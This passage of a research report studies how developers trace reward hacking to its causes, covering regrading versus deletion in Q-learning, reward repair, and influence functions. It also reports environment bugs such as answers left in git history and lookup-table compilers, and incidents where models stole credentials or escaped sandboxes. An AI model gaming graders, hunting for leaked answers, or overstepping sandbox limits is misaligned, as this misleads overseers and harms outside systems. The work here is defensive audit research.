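Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, compared deletion with regrading in a setting simple enough to compute both exactly. Their agent drives a car in CARLA, a traffic simulator, and learns by Q-learning. This method keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Each step of driving updates one entry:

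Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the step size, and γ, which is 0.98, slightly discounts later rewards. If the episode ends at that step, the term with γ drops out.

Five times a second, the agent chose among nine combinations of steering and pedals. It earned reward for progress along the route. It lost 100 points for leaving the road, which also ended the episode, and 1 point for a minor hazard such as touching the edge of the lane. The researchers call an update a bad experience if it included either kind of event. They replayed the log from the same starting table in three ways: with every update, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties. The penalties were correct, so removing them is the reverse of repairing a grader that rewards hacks, but the calculation is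 the same.

The agent learned in six stages of increasing difficulty. In three of them, the replays differed by at most two in how many of 40 test drives reached the goal. The table shows these counts for the other three stages.

| Training stage | All updates | Bad experiences deleted | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
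| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing the penalties did far more damage than deleting the experiences. Deleting the experiences of driving straight at a junction leaves the agent with little information about that action. Removing the penalty instead teaches the agent that driving straight earns some progress, so regrading is not a milder form of deletion.

Irfan and colleagues also traced individual decisions. They picked 47 situations that occurred shortly before one of the altered agents failed and in which the fully trained agent would have acted differently. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose deletion or regrading would change the trained agent's choice. In 46 cases, they found a group whose deletion or regrading made the trained agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained a single experience.

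In one of these situations, the trained agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. This preference came from training episode 435, when driving straight on from the same situation had taken the car off the road. With that experience in the log, the agent valued braking above driving on by 6.14 points. When the experience was deleted, the agent valued driving on above braking by 1.49 points, so it drove on. When only the penalty was removed, braking still led by 0.48 points, so the agent braked. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 points by which the experience shifted the margin, or about three-quarters, but an auditor who checked only whether the choice changed would conclude that the penalty was irrelevant.

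One test of these explanations deleted the same number of other bad experiences at random. This never changed a choice, which is unsurprising because each update alters only one entry of a table. A harder test deleted ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the rejected action in the same situation. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so the bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

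Exact replay was possible because the researchers had saved the starting table and logged every transition and step size, and because redoing an update takes little arithmetic. Q-learning can also learn from actions that another policy chose, so the log remains usable after the agent changes. An auditor of a language model could also, in principle, redo the logged updates, given the checkpoint, the optimiser's state and the full text. But each update changes millions or billions of parameters and takes considerable computation, and policy-gradient methods assume that the rollouts came from the current model or one close to it.

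The contrast between deletion and regrading is also different there. In Q-learning, the agent still learns from an experience with a reward of zero. Falling into a hole in FrozenLake earns 0, so deleting the falls removed no penalty, but it lowered the success rate from 11 to 7.5 percent. Under GRPO, a rollout's own update is proportional to its advantage, so deleting the rollout has the same direct effect as setting its advantage to zero. Correcting a hack's score usually makes its advantage negative.

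D'BEAST's replays keep later data as logged, so they don't show how a retrained agent would have explored. The researchers trained each stage only once, and many of the agent's choices were near ties, which small edits can change. Deleting the bad experiences from the full task also removed 22 percent of its updates, and no comparison removed as many ordinary updates. The amount of data removed may therefore explain some of the drop from 33 successes to none.

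### Finding where a reward function is wrong

Regrading requires someone to know the right score. For a coding problem, a better test suite may supply it. It is harder when a hand-written reward covers thousands of situations and is wrong in only a few. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, treat the true reward as the written one plus an unknown correction g:

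true reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

A neural network learns g from judgements about behaviour. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. It then refits g and uses the corrected reward in the next round.

If a judge prefers the reference trajectory but the written reward ranks the hack higher, the hack's reward could be too high or the reference's too low. The preference alone can't settle which. The researchers assume that hacks usually come from rewards that are too generous, so they minimise

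preference loss + λ₁ · average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ · average of g(τ_preferred)² over wrongly ranked pairs

where g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. The term with λ₁ discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with the judge. The term with λ₂ discourages raising the preferred trajectory's score, so the method tends to lower the other one. Both weights shrink over time, which lets the data overrule the assumption.

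The tests covered four tasks known for reward hacking, none of which involved a language model. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles couldn't merge. In another, an agent meant to water tomatoes instead went to a spot from which they all looked watered. Preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, averaged over three seeds, and its policies outperformed the reference policies.

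Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds, a test developers need before relying on a repair. The repaired rewards reliably produced good policies. Longer training did no harm in the traffic task or a pandemic lockdown task, but performance eventually deteriorated in an insulin dosing task, probably because the repaired reward still contained an error that the policy could exploit.

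Strongly negative values of g show which parts of the reward to inspect first, but they are weaker evidence of exactly where an error is. The judge compared whole trajectories, and the loss penalizes each trajectory's total correction, so the network could spread a correction along the trajectory in several ways that fit equally well. The experiments mainly measured whether the repaired reward trained good policies, which it can do even if g puts a correction in slightly the wrong place.

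### From a wrong score to the preferences behind it

A learned reward model has no rule that a developer can read and correct. If it gives a hack a high score, the auditor has to take a second tracing step, from the score to the preference examples that taught it. Each example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, as in DPO, and the usual training loss for it is

ℓ = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

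where r is the reward model's score. Training lowers the loss by moving the two scores apart.

This is easier in one respect than tracing the hack to rollouts, because the preference dataset is usually complete before the reward model's training starts. Removing an example therefore doesn't change the others, and influence functions apply in roughly their original form. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores each example with Koh and Liang's formula, but uses the loss on a whole validation set and reverses the sign, so a positive score means that giving the example more weight would make the reward model worse on that set.

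The validation set determines what the scores explain. To find labels that favoured long answers regardless of quality, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short, and to find labels that favoured flattery, 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective. An auditor tracing a hack could pair hacks with honest answers to the same prompts and mark the honest answers as better. Small sets may be enough, since 50 examples worked well in these tests. But the examples have to resemble the training data. When the researchers took the validation pairs from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.8 to 0.62.

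They obtained that 0.8 by planting errors in 15,000 pairs from a published Anthropic dataset, flipping 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.17 percent to favour sycophantic ones. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. Influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on outliers or the reward model's uncertainty. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did.

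A test on the original, unflipped data gives a better idea of what to expect in an audit. Human reviewers examined the 100 examples that the length test scored as most harmful. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. Using the scores therefore found more than three times as many bad labels as random checking, but more than half of the flagged examples were not clearly mislabelled.

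Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of the most harmful examples and retrained the reward model, which became significantly more accurate on the targeted validation sets. This is causal evidence that the original labels had made the reward model less accurate on those sets. They didn't train a language model with the reward model, so they didn't test whether the examples would have taught a language model a habit.

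An effect on the reward model may carry over only weakly to the policy. Chen and colleagues planted preferences for a stylistic quirk to detect unauthorised training. They found that the bias was weaker in the policy after reinforcement learning than in the reward model, but still measurable. Reinforcement learning can also turn a small scoring advantage into a behaviour that appears in nearly every answer. An auditor therefore can't multiply an example's influence on the reward model by a fixed factor to get its influence on the policy.

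The wrong score may also not come from a bad example. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. An influence function will still rank some examples at the top, but the fault may be that the data lacks examples that would have taught the reward model to give such answers low scores. In that case, the useful experiment is to add such examples.

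Even when an auditor correctly identifies the error behind a hack, adding data to repair it can leave plenty of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that developers retrained after a policy had exploited it, adding about 15,000 preference pairs aimed at the known exploits to an original set of about 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too, mostly in different ways. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, had more success by training a separate model to search for exploits and using its outputs to retrain the reward model. This reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of cheating on coding tasks after reinforcement learning from 56.9 to 32.3 percent, but the rate before reinforcement learning had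 been only 3.8 percent.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a habit in its released models to one reward signal. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and didn't seem alarming.

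With GPT-5.4 the mentions increased again, and this time they clustered in conversations where the user had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. By these figures, the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The prompt alone might have caused this, so the investigators checked the training data. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

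Comparing outputs on the same task is important because some tasks may invite both whimsical metaphors and high scores. It also resembles what the training algorithm does when it compares rollouts with a baseline. Consider an idealised learner that changes each output's probability in proportion to that probability and to the output's advantage. On a given task, its log-odds of mentioning a goblin grow at a rate proportional to

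average reward with the word − average reward without it

This holds even if the grader gave no credit for goblins themselves and only rewarded playful writing, which happened to contain them. A correlation between the word and higher reward in the rollouts is enough for the word to spread.

Repairing the reward also requires knowing what the grader was rewarding. If it rewarded the word itself, a developer could correct for that, but if it rewarded a style that tends to include the word, the correction might only replace goblins with another creature. A developer could test this by swapping "goblin" for a neutral word in the same outputs and scoring them again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The 76.2 percent figure is also only the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and doesn't show how large the difference was.

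The comparison points to a reward signal rather than to any particular rollouts. This was probably the more useful finding, because the reward would have favoured new goblins even if someone had deleted the old ones.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in outputs written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from outputs with the prompt to those without it. This is plausible, but mentions would also have risen in parallel if something else in training had encouraged goblins under every prompt. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would separate these explanations, but the account includes no such run.

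A later experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under each of 15 system prompts, and did the same for three other behaviours. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblins spread to most other prompts. With some more distinctive training prompts, the goblins appeared mostly under the prompt used in training. Behaviours tended to stay more confined when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

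The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's reward. It also raises the question of why a personality as distinctive as Nerdy didn't do more to keep the habit from spreading. Training history may be part of the answer, because Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model without a system prompt made behaviours it later learned under other prompts spread more widely.

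OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A rewarded tic can then enter the data that trains the next model, which produces it more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor who searched only the latest reinforcement-learning log could miss where the habit entered the model, as could also happen with the cheating solutions in Countdown-Code's warm-up data.

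OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. With several remedies in place at once, no one could tell from a later decline which had worked.

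The drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 after the personality was withdrawn is weak evidence about the reward's role, because removing a prompt that produced two-thirds of the mentions would have lowered the total however the model had learned the word. The same-task comparison and the parallel increases during training together make the reward signal a likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown without a run that omits it.

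The goblin habit only partly resembles reward hacking. The reward encouraged something its designers hadn't intended, but the model still answered the question in the playful style they had asked for. A word is also much easier to search for than most hacks. The same-task comparison needs outputs with and without the behaviour. Once a hack has taken over, there may be no outputs without it, so a developer would have to use rollouts from earlier in the run. The log must also record each part of the reward separately, because developers could not have identified the Nerdy signal from a combined score.

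## Environment bugs and audits of agentic training

OpenAI's investigators knew which word to search for. Developers who train agents often start with less information, because the model works with tools for hours in many different environments, and nobody knows in advance which ones it can cheat.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe how they looked for such bugs during a large training run. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which one copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. The copies share files and a message board. Training used 147 environments, and some episodes lasted more than five hours. Every token that any agent in the organisation writes gets the same advantage, so if one specialist copies a solution from the internet, the update also reinforces its manager's plan and the reviewer's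 comments.

### Auditing a run while it trains

Zarov and colleagues audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They extracted each session's tool results, rewards, errors and reason for finishing. They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results, and measured how many sessions crashed. They also searched for suspicious commands, including reads of the grader's files and downloads from code-hosting sites.

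The researchers also checked whether many sessions ended with exactly the same score, since a constant answer may be earning it. In one environment, the agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Printing "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the researchers rebuilt the submitted program from the log and checked what it did.

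They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table shows some of the main categories, which overlap.

| Fault | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leaked to the model | Feedback that names the hidden tests | 60 |
| Sessions killed by technical failures | Memory limits, stalled servers | 49 |
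| Misgraded or broken tasks | Wrong reference answers, tests that no solution can pass | 34 |
| Constant answers that score well | Printing "error" every time | 16 |
| Work delegated to an existing tool | A "Rust" server that starts a Python one | 15 |
| Solution left in or near the environment | The fix in the repository's history | 14 |
| Badly designed reward | Reward that grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
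| Lookup tables | A program that stores the expected outputs | 2 |

These counts measure how widespread each fault was, which can differ greatly from how much reward it produced. Lookup tables affected only two environments, but in one of them a table scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The task was to write a C compiler, and the sandbox contained the public test programs and gcc, a standard compiler. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The environment graded on altered copies of the programs to prevent this, but it changed only spacing and variable names. The table ignored both, so it matched all 518 altered programs. After the researchers changed the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them.

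Technical failures belong in the same audit. If the environment returns a zero because a server stalled, training treats the zero as a real grade. Zarov and colleagues point out that such zeros correlate with what the model was doing, so they bias learning as well as adding noise. Suppose honest solutions take long enough to hit a time limit and a hack finishes quickly. The model would then learn to prefer the hack partly because of the time limit, and a search for cheating wouldn't reveal the time limit's role.

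### Answers left in version history

Several independent investigations found the same kind of leak. To build a training task, developers often take a real project, rewind it to just before someone fixed a bug, and ask the model to fix it. If they leave the later changes in git, the system that stores the project's history, the model can look up the original fix.

Zarov and colleagues found this fault in public environments that other researchers use. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included the full history. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from another collection, the finished solution was still on the project's main branch. In SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code, one command showed the inserted bug and another restored the original file.

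The researchers rebuilt the repositories so that nothing later than the task remained. In one audit after that, 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so they received about 87 percent of all the reward. The researchers then restricted network access, which took care because agents also need to download ordinary software packages. For some tasks, the package registry itself would supply a later version of the project that included the fix.

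He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, observed the same routes while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-smith tasks. Their model searched the git history, downloaded source code from GitHub with command-line tools, got it through Python's package installer, and wrote Python code to fetch it. The researchers found several of these hacks by having AI agents read the recorded rollouts, then disabled git, hid its files and blocked most network access.

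They also found that 18,033 of SWE-smith's 59,136 tasks had no problem description, and removed those tasks. An agent can't work out what to fix from an empty description, so looking for the original code may be its best chance of earning the reward. An audit that only checked for leaks would not reveal this incentive to use them.

### Does the habit come from the leaks?

Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) tested whether finished models still look for leaked answers when there are none. Eight models from several developers each tried 20 tasks three times. The tasks came from three large open-source projects: Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The repositories contained no later history, and the sandbox had no network access.

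Nearly every model searched for the answer on at least some tasks. They typically tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. Some looked for later branches, some searched git's internal storage for deleted commits, and some searched the whole disk for another copy of the source. None searched on two of the easier tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that the setup looked like a benchmark and that such benchmarks might leave the fix in the repository.

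Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is a reasonable guess, given how many public environments had the fault. But the study examined only finished models, which could also have learned the trick from text about it, since people had publicly reported the leak in a well-known benchmark by 2025. Honest engineers also use some of the commands counted as cheating, such as listing installed libraries. Gui acknowledges this for one task, which involved a build failure. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with the leaked history and one without, and then run both in Gui's sealed environment.

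An audit of training rollouts is better evidence than this because it shows that the bug existed, the model used it, and training rewarded the model for doing so. It still doesn't show how much the bug contributed to the final habit. If 14 environments left solutions accessible, fixing any one of them might change very little. The 0.58 and 0.05 figures also come from sessions on different tasks, and some projects may be easier both to find online and to fix. Comparing rollouts on the same task would avoid that problem, as it did in the goblin investigation.

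Repairs made during a run offer some further evidence because each has a date. Fixing a bug immediately reduces successful hacks, whatever the model has learned, so how often the model still tries is a more useful measure. If attempts also decline in environments that nobody changed, the repaired bug was probably helping to sustain the behavior. One run had 305 repairs, though, and many took effect at around the same time, so separating their effects would be difficult.

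### Anthropic's rollback and its 80 hackable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's environments multiplied faster than staff could check them. By the spring of 2026, reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

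Anthropic had already discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint without these behaviours and changed the environments before continuing.

The rollback narrows the search considerably. If the earlier checkpoint lacked a behaviour and the later one had it, the model learned it during those three days, although earlier training may have made it easier to learn. Anthropic attributes the notes to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The content of the notes fits this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had resumed training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the old environments and once with the new.

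In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic also deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated tests it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack.

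This is good evidence that the 80 environments together can teach harmful behaviour. Because they were real environments, the result is more relevant to ordinary training than one from an invented task. But the starting checkpoint had neither the hackable environments nor the additional reinforcement learning that the final model had. A closer comparison would give the same checkpoint an equal amount of training on repaired versions of the 80 environments. The experiment also treats the environments as one group, so five of them might account for most of the effect, or all 80 might contribute a little. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and describe reward hacking as a plausible risk factor in recent real incidents.

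### An incident with no single root cause

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to it by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software while repeatedly reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model had plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

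The company then searched its training for the cause. It used a classifier to find milder versions of the behaviour, in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, such reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 percent late. The company also searched more narrowly for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because the environment was simulated. These occurred in about 0.025 percent of episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks where flaws in the environment made the intended solution unavailable.

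Anthropic concludes that its environments don't obviously encourage the behaviour, because the rates didn't rise during training. But the flawed tasks could have reinforced the reasoning while other training reduced it by more. And 0.025 percent is 250 episodes in every million, which could matter if those episodes earned unusually high advantages. Comparing their rewards with those of other attempts at the same tasks would better show whether training encouraged them.

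One category in the search concerns mislabelled rewards, a possible cause that is easy to overlook. In 15.5 percent of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model guessed at the answer key. In the published example, it decides that the correct answer is 7 but gives 6 because it expects the key to contain 6. That answer would be rewarded if the key wrongly listed 6. Anthropic's figures cover only how often the model guessed, not whether the keys were wrong in those episodes, so they don't show that mislabelled rewards caused the behaviour.

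Anthropic found no single root cause, but biased reasoning was less severe in its later models. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 in simulated tests, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic hypothesizes that changes to its training environments explain the improvement. Some of the new environments give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure.

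The best evidence comes from two branches of the same training run, which both started from a checkpoint with an average score of about 5.2. The score fell to about 4.1 in the branch that became Mythos 5 and to about 2.8 in the branch with more of these alignment environments. Their shared starting point removes many of the differences that make separate models hard to compare.

This comparison used only one training run per branch, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary by chance. The released version of Mythos 5 also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which may have contributed to the difference. Most importantly, the experiment shows that certain environments can reduce the behaviour, but they could do so whether it came from flawed tasks, from the many simulated websites in training, or from text the model read before reinforcement learning.

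### Planting bugs to test the audit

Developers can't measure how many bugs an audit missed unless they know which bugs were there. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) build hacks into an environment so that a program can detect their use with certainty. They added a small file system to a collection of text games. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, one file contains the answer. Another contains the game's source code with a planted bug, which makes the game accept words that are too short and fill in the correct missing letters. The environment records a hack whenever the model opens the answer file or exploits the bug.

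Across 12 models playing sequences of three games, the average rate was 12.7 percent for reading a hidden answer and 34.8 percent for exploiting a planted bug. The labels are exact about what a model did but less exact about why, since it may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. A recorded hack also may not have earned any reward, because a model can read the answer and still lose.

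In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in context. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. Its parameters didn't change between games, so the repetition came from the text in its context. Auditors of long episodes should therefore be careful about counting ten hacks in one episode as ten separate pieces of evidence about what training taught.

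Roth and colleagues leave training in these environments for future work, but such training would be a useful test of attribution. With two planted hacks, four kinds of training run would cover every combination of with and without each one. Researchers could then compare an attribution method's ranking with the actual effect of each bug.

Another test is whether a method helps someone repair a fault. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark for this but don't yet have results. They would damage small reinforcement learning systems in known ways, such as a reward that makes an agent hover near minor treasures instead of crossing the map to a large one. A coding agent based on a language model, standing in for a human developer, would then use an explanation method to find the fault and retrain the system.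 Its score would be

(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the fault − performance when broken)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose the broken system earns 20 points, an undamaged one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 80. The score is 0.75. If the coding agent would have reached 0.65 without any explanation, the method gets credit for only 0.10. At the other extreme, the researchers would give the coding agent a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair.

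They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. A list of high-scoring rollouts could easily do this. If it contained hundreds of late repetitions of a hack, a developer might write a filter for that hack and leave the faulty grader in place. The proposed benchmark doesn't include methods that trace behaviour to training data, but its design would suit them. One group of coding agents could get the log and a ranked list of rollouts, while another could get the log and only a search tool.

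### What a log has to contain

Nearly every method for tracing a hack depends on records that developers must decide to keep before they know about the hack. The log should contain the original tokens and the probability of each one when the model wrote it, both of which Zarov and colleagues store. Text alone isn't enough, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as "h" and "aving", but the software later splits the word into "hav" and "ing". Anyone who recalculates the rollout's probability from the text would then be using tokens that the model never chose.

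The log must also record which training samples came from the same episode. Agent software often summarises a long conversation or starts helper agents, which splits an episode into several samples. In He and colleagues' coding runs, the average episode became 2.4 samples. Suppose one episode earns a reward of 1 and splits into three samples, while another on the same prompt earns 0 and remains one sample. The average reward is 1/2 if the algorithm averages over episodes but 3/4 if it averages over samples. An auditor can't reconstruct the advantages without knowing which average the algorithm used.

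Training may also continue while an episode is in progress. In *Avalon-M1*, unfinished episodes resume with the updated model, so different parts of one rollout can come from different parameters. The log should therefore record which model version generated each part. It should also include the versions of the environment, grader, agent software and network rules, because after 305 repairs a task's name no longer identifies what the model saw. Random seeds make it easier to repeat the task order and sampling, though timing differences between parallel agents can still change what happens.

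Checkpoints must include the optimiser's state as well as the parameters for training to resume as before. The rough storage estimates below assume a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size Nautiyal used, and 19.3 million rollouts, the number from the SimHack experiments.

| Record | Size of one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at 16 bits per number | 3 GB | 58,000 TB for 19.3 million rollouts |
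| Compressed gradient of 65,536 numbers at 32 bits | 0.26 MB | 5 TB for 19.3 million rollouts |
| Tokens and probabilities for 10,000 tokens | 0.08 MB | 1.5 TB for 19.3 million rollouts |
| Checkpoint with optimiser state, at 14 bytes per parameter | 21 GB | 2.1 TB for 100 checkpoints |

Full gradients are too large to store, but everything else fits on a modest storage system. If a developer has to choose, the tokens and checkpoints are more useful to keep than the compressed gradients. An auditor can use them to compute gradients later for only the suspect rollouts, but can't recover a rollout's text from its compressed gradient. Compressed gradients are ready to use when someone discovers a hack, provided the developer also keeps the random assignment used to compress them. Checkpoints are the main difficulty for larger models. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 120-billion-parameter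 model takes about 1.7 TB, so developers would probably save them less often.

### Restarting an episode from the middle

Some environments let a researcher save the state of an episode, go back to it and try something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this to work out which actions in a long coding session deserve credit. Their method picks up to four points in a finished rollout where the model was uncertain, favouring those where it changed a file. At each point it restores the saved state, makes the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is then

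reward of the original rollout − reward of the alternative rollout

Suppose an agent read the fix in the git history and passed the tests. If it usually fails when it takes a different action at that point, the reward came from reading the history. If it still passes, it may have solved the problem honestly or downloaded the fix from GitHub, and the auditor has to read the alternative rollouts to tell which. A single continuation gives a very noisy estimate of the success rate because every reward is 0 or 1. With 100 continuations, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

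The method requires an environment that behaves the same way each time. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns. Their full training run took 321 GPU-hours, versus 188 for ordinary GRPO. The extra information helped the model learn. It solved 41.7 percent of problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with 36.7 percent for ordinary GRPO given the same time on the same hardware.

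The parameters stay the same in every branch, so the comparison measures how much one action mattered to one episode, not what taught the agent to look in the git history. Removing that episode from training might have no effect on the final model, even if the action decided the episode's outcome. Anthropic used a similar technique in its incident assessment, restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making the environment look more real hardly changed what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. This gave Anthropic information about the model's reasoning during the incident, but the company still had to look elsewhere for the cause in training.

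Restarting episodes can still help auditors examine training. If an auditor restarts an episode and finds that one command out of a hundred earned the reward, they can calculate a gradient for that command alone instead of the whole rollout.

### A staged audit

An auditor can combine these methods by starting with the ones that take the fewest resources and using the more demanding ones on fewer suspect episodes. Suppose a finished coding model searches git history for answers, and its developer has kept the records described above.

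The auditor should first search for all rollouts in which the model attempted to obtain the fix, by any route, whether or not it succeeded. The auditor should also search the supervised data and sample from the model before reinforcement learning, in case the behaviour predates it. This stage should produce a list of suspected bugs and an estimate of when the behaviour took off.

Next, the auditor compares each part of the reward between rollouts with and without the behaviour on the same task. The comparison should cover the period before the hack became dominant. A bug that the model used often can move down the list if it never earned more reward than honest work, while a rare one should move up if it earned very high reward on hard problems.

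Gradient scores are the third step, to be used only if there are still too many suspects to test. They should use a checkpoint from the period when the behaviour was spreading, and they have to pass the checks from the planted-behaviour tests. If they fail those checks, it is better to group the rollouts by environment bug without ranking them.

The last stage is to remove a suspected cause and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour increased sharply. One set of runs continues unchanged. In another, the developer repairs the suspected bug or drops every rollout that uses it, including those generated during retraining. In a third, the developer drops an equal number of other rewarded rollouts as a control. The auditor then tests all the models in a sealed environment like Gui's and counts how often they search for the answer, because a repaired environment would make the searches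 fail and so hide the habit.

Each set needs several random seeds. If all five unaltered runs learn the habit, at least four of the five altered runs must avoid it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level in Fisher's exact test. Five seeds for each of the three sets makes 15 runs. Wong and colleagues needed 8 to 12 GPU-hours for each complete run of a four-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 15 runs would take at most 180 GPU-hours, and many research groups have that much compute.

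Fifteen runs of a frontier model would cost far more. A developer could test the suspected bug on a smaller model, but the larger one may have learned the habit differently. Or it could train a single pair of branches from a shared checkpoint, as Anthropic did, though only an effect much larger than the usual variation between runs would then be convincing.
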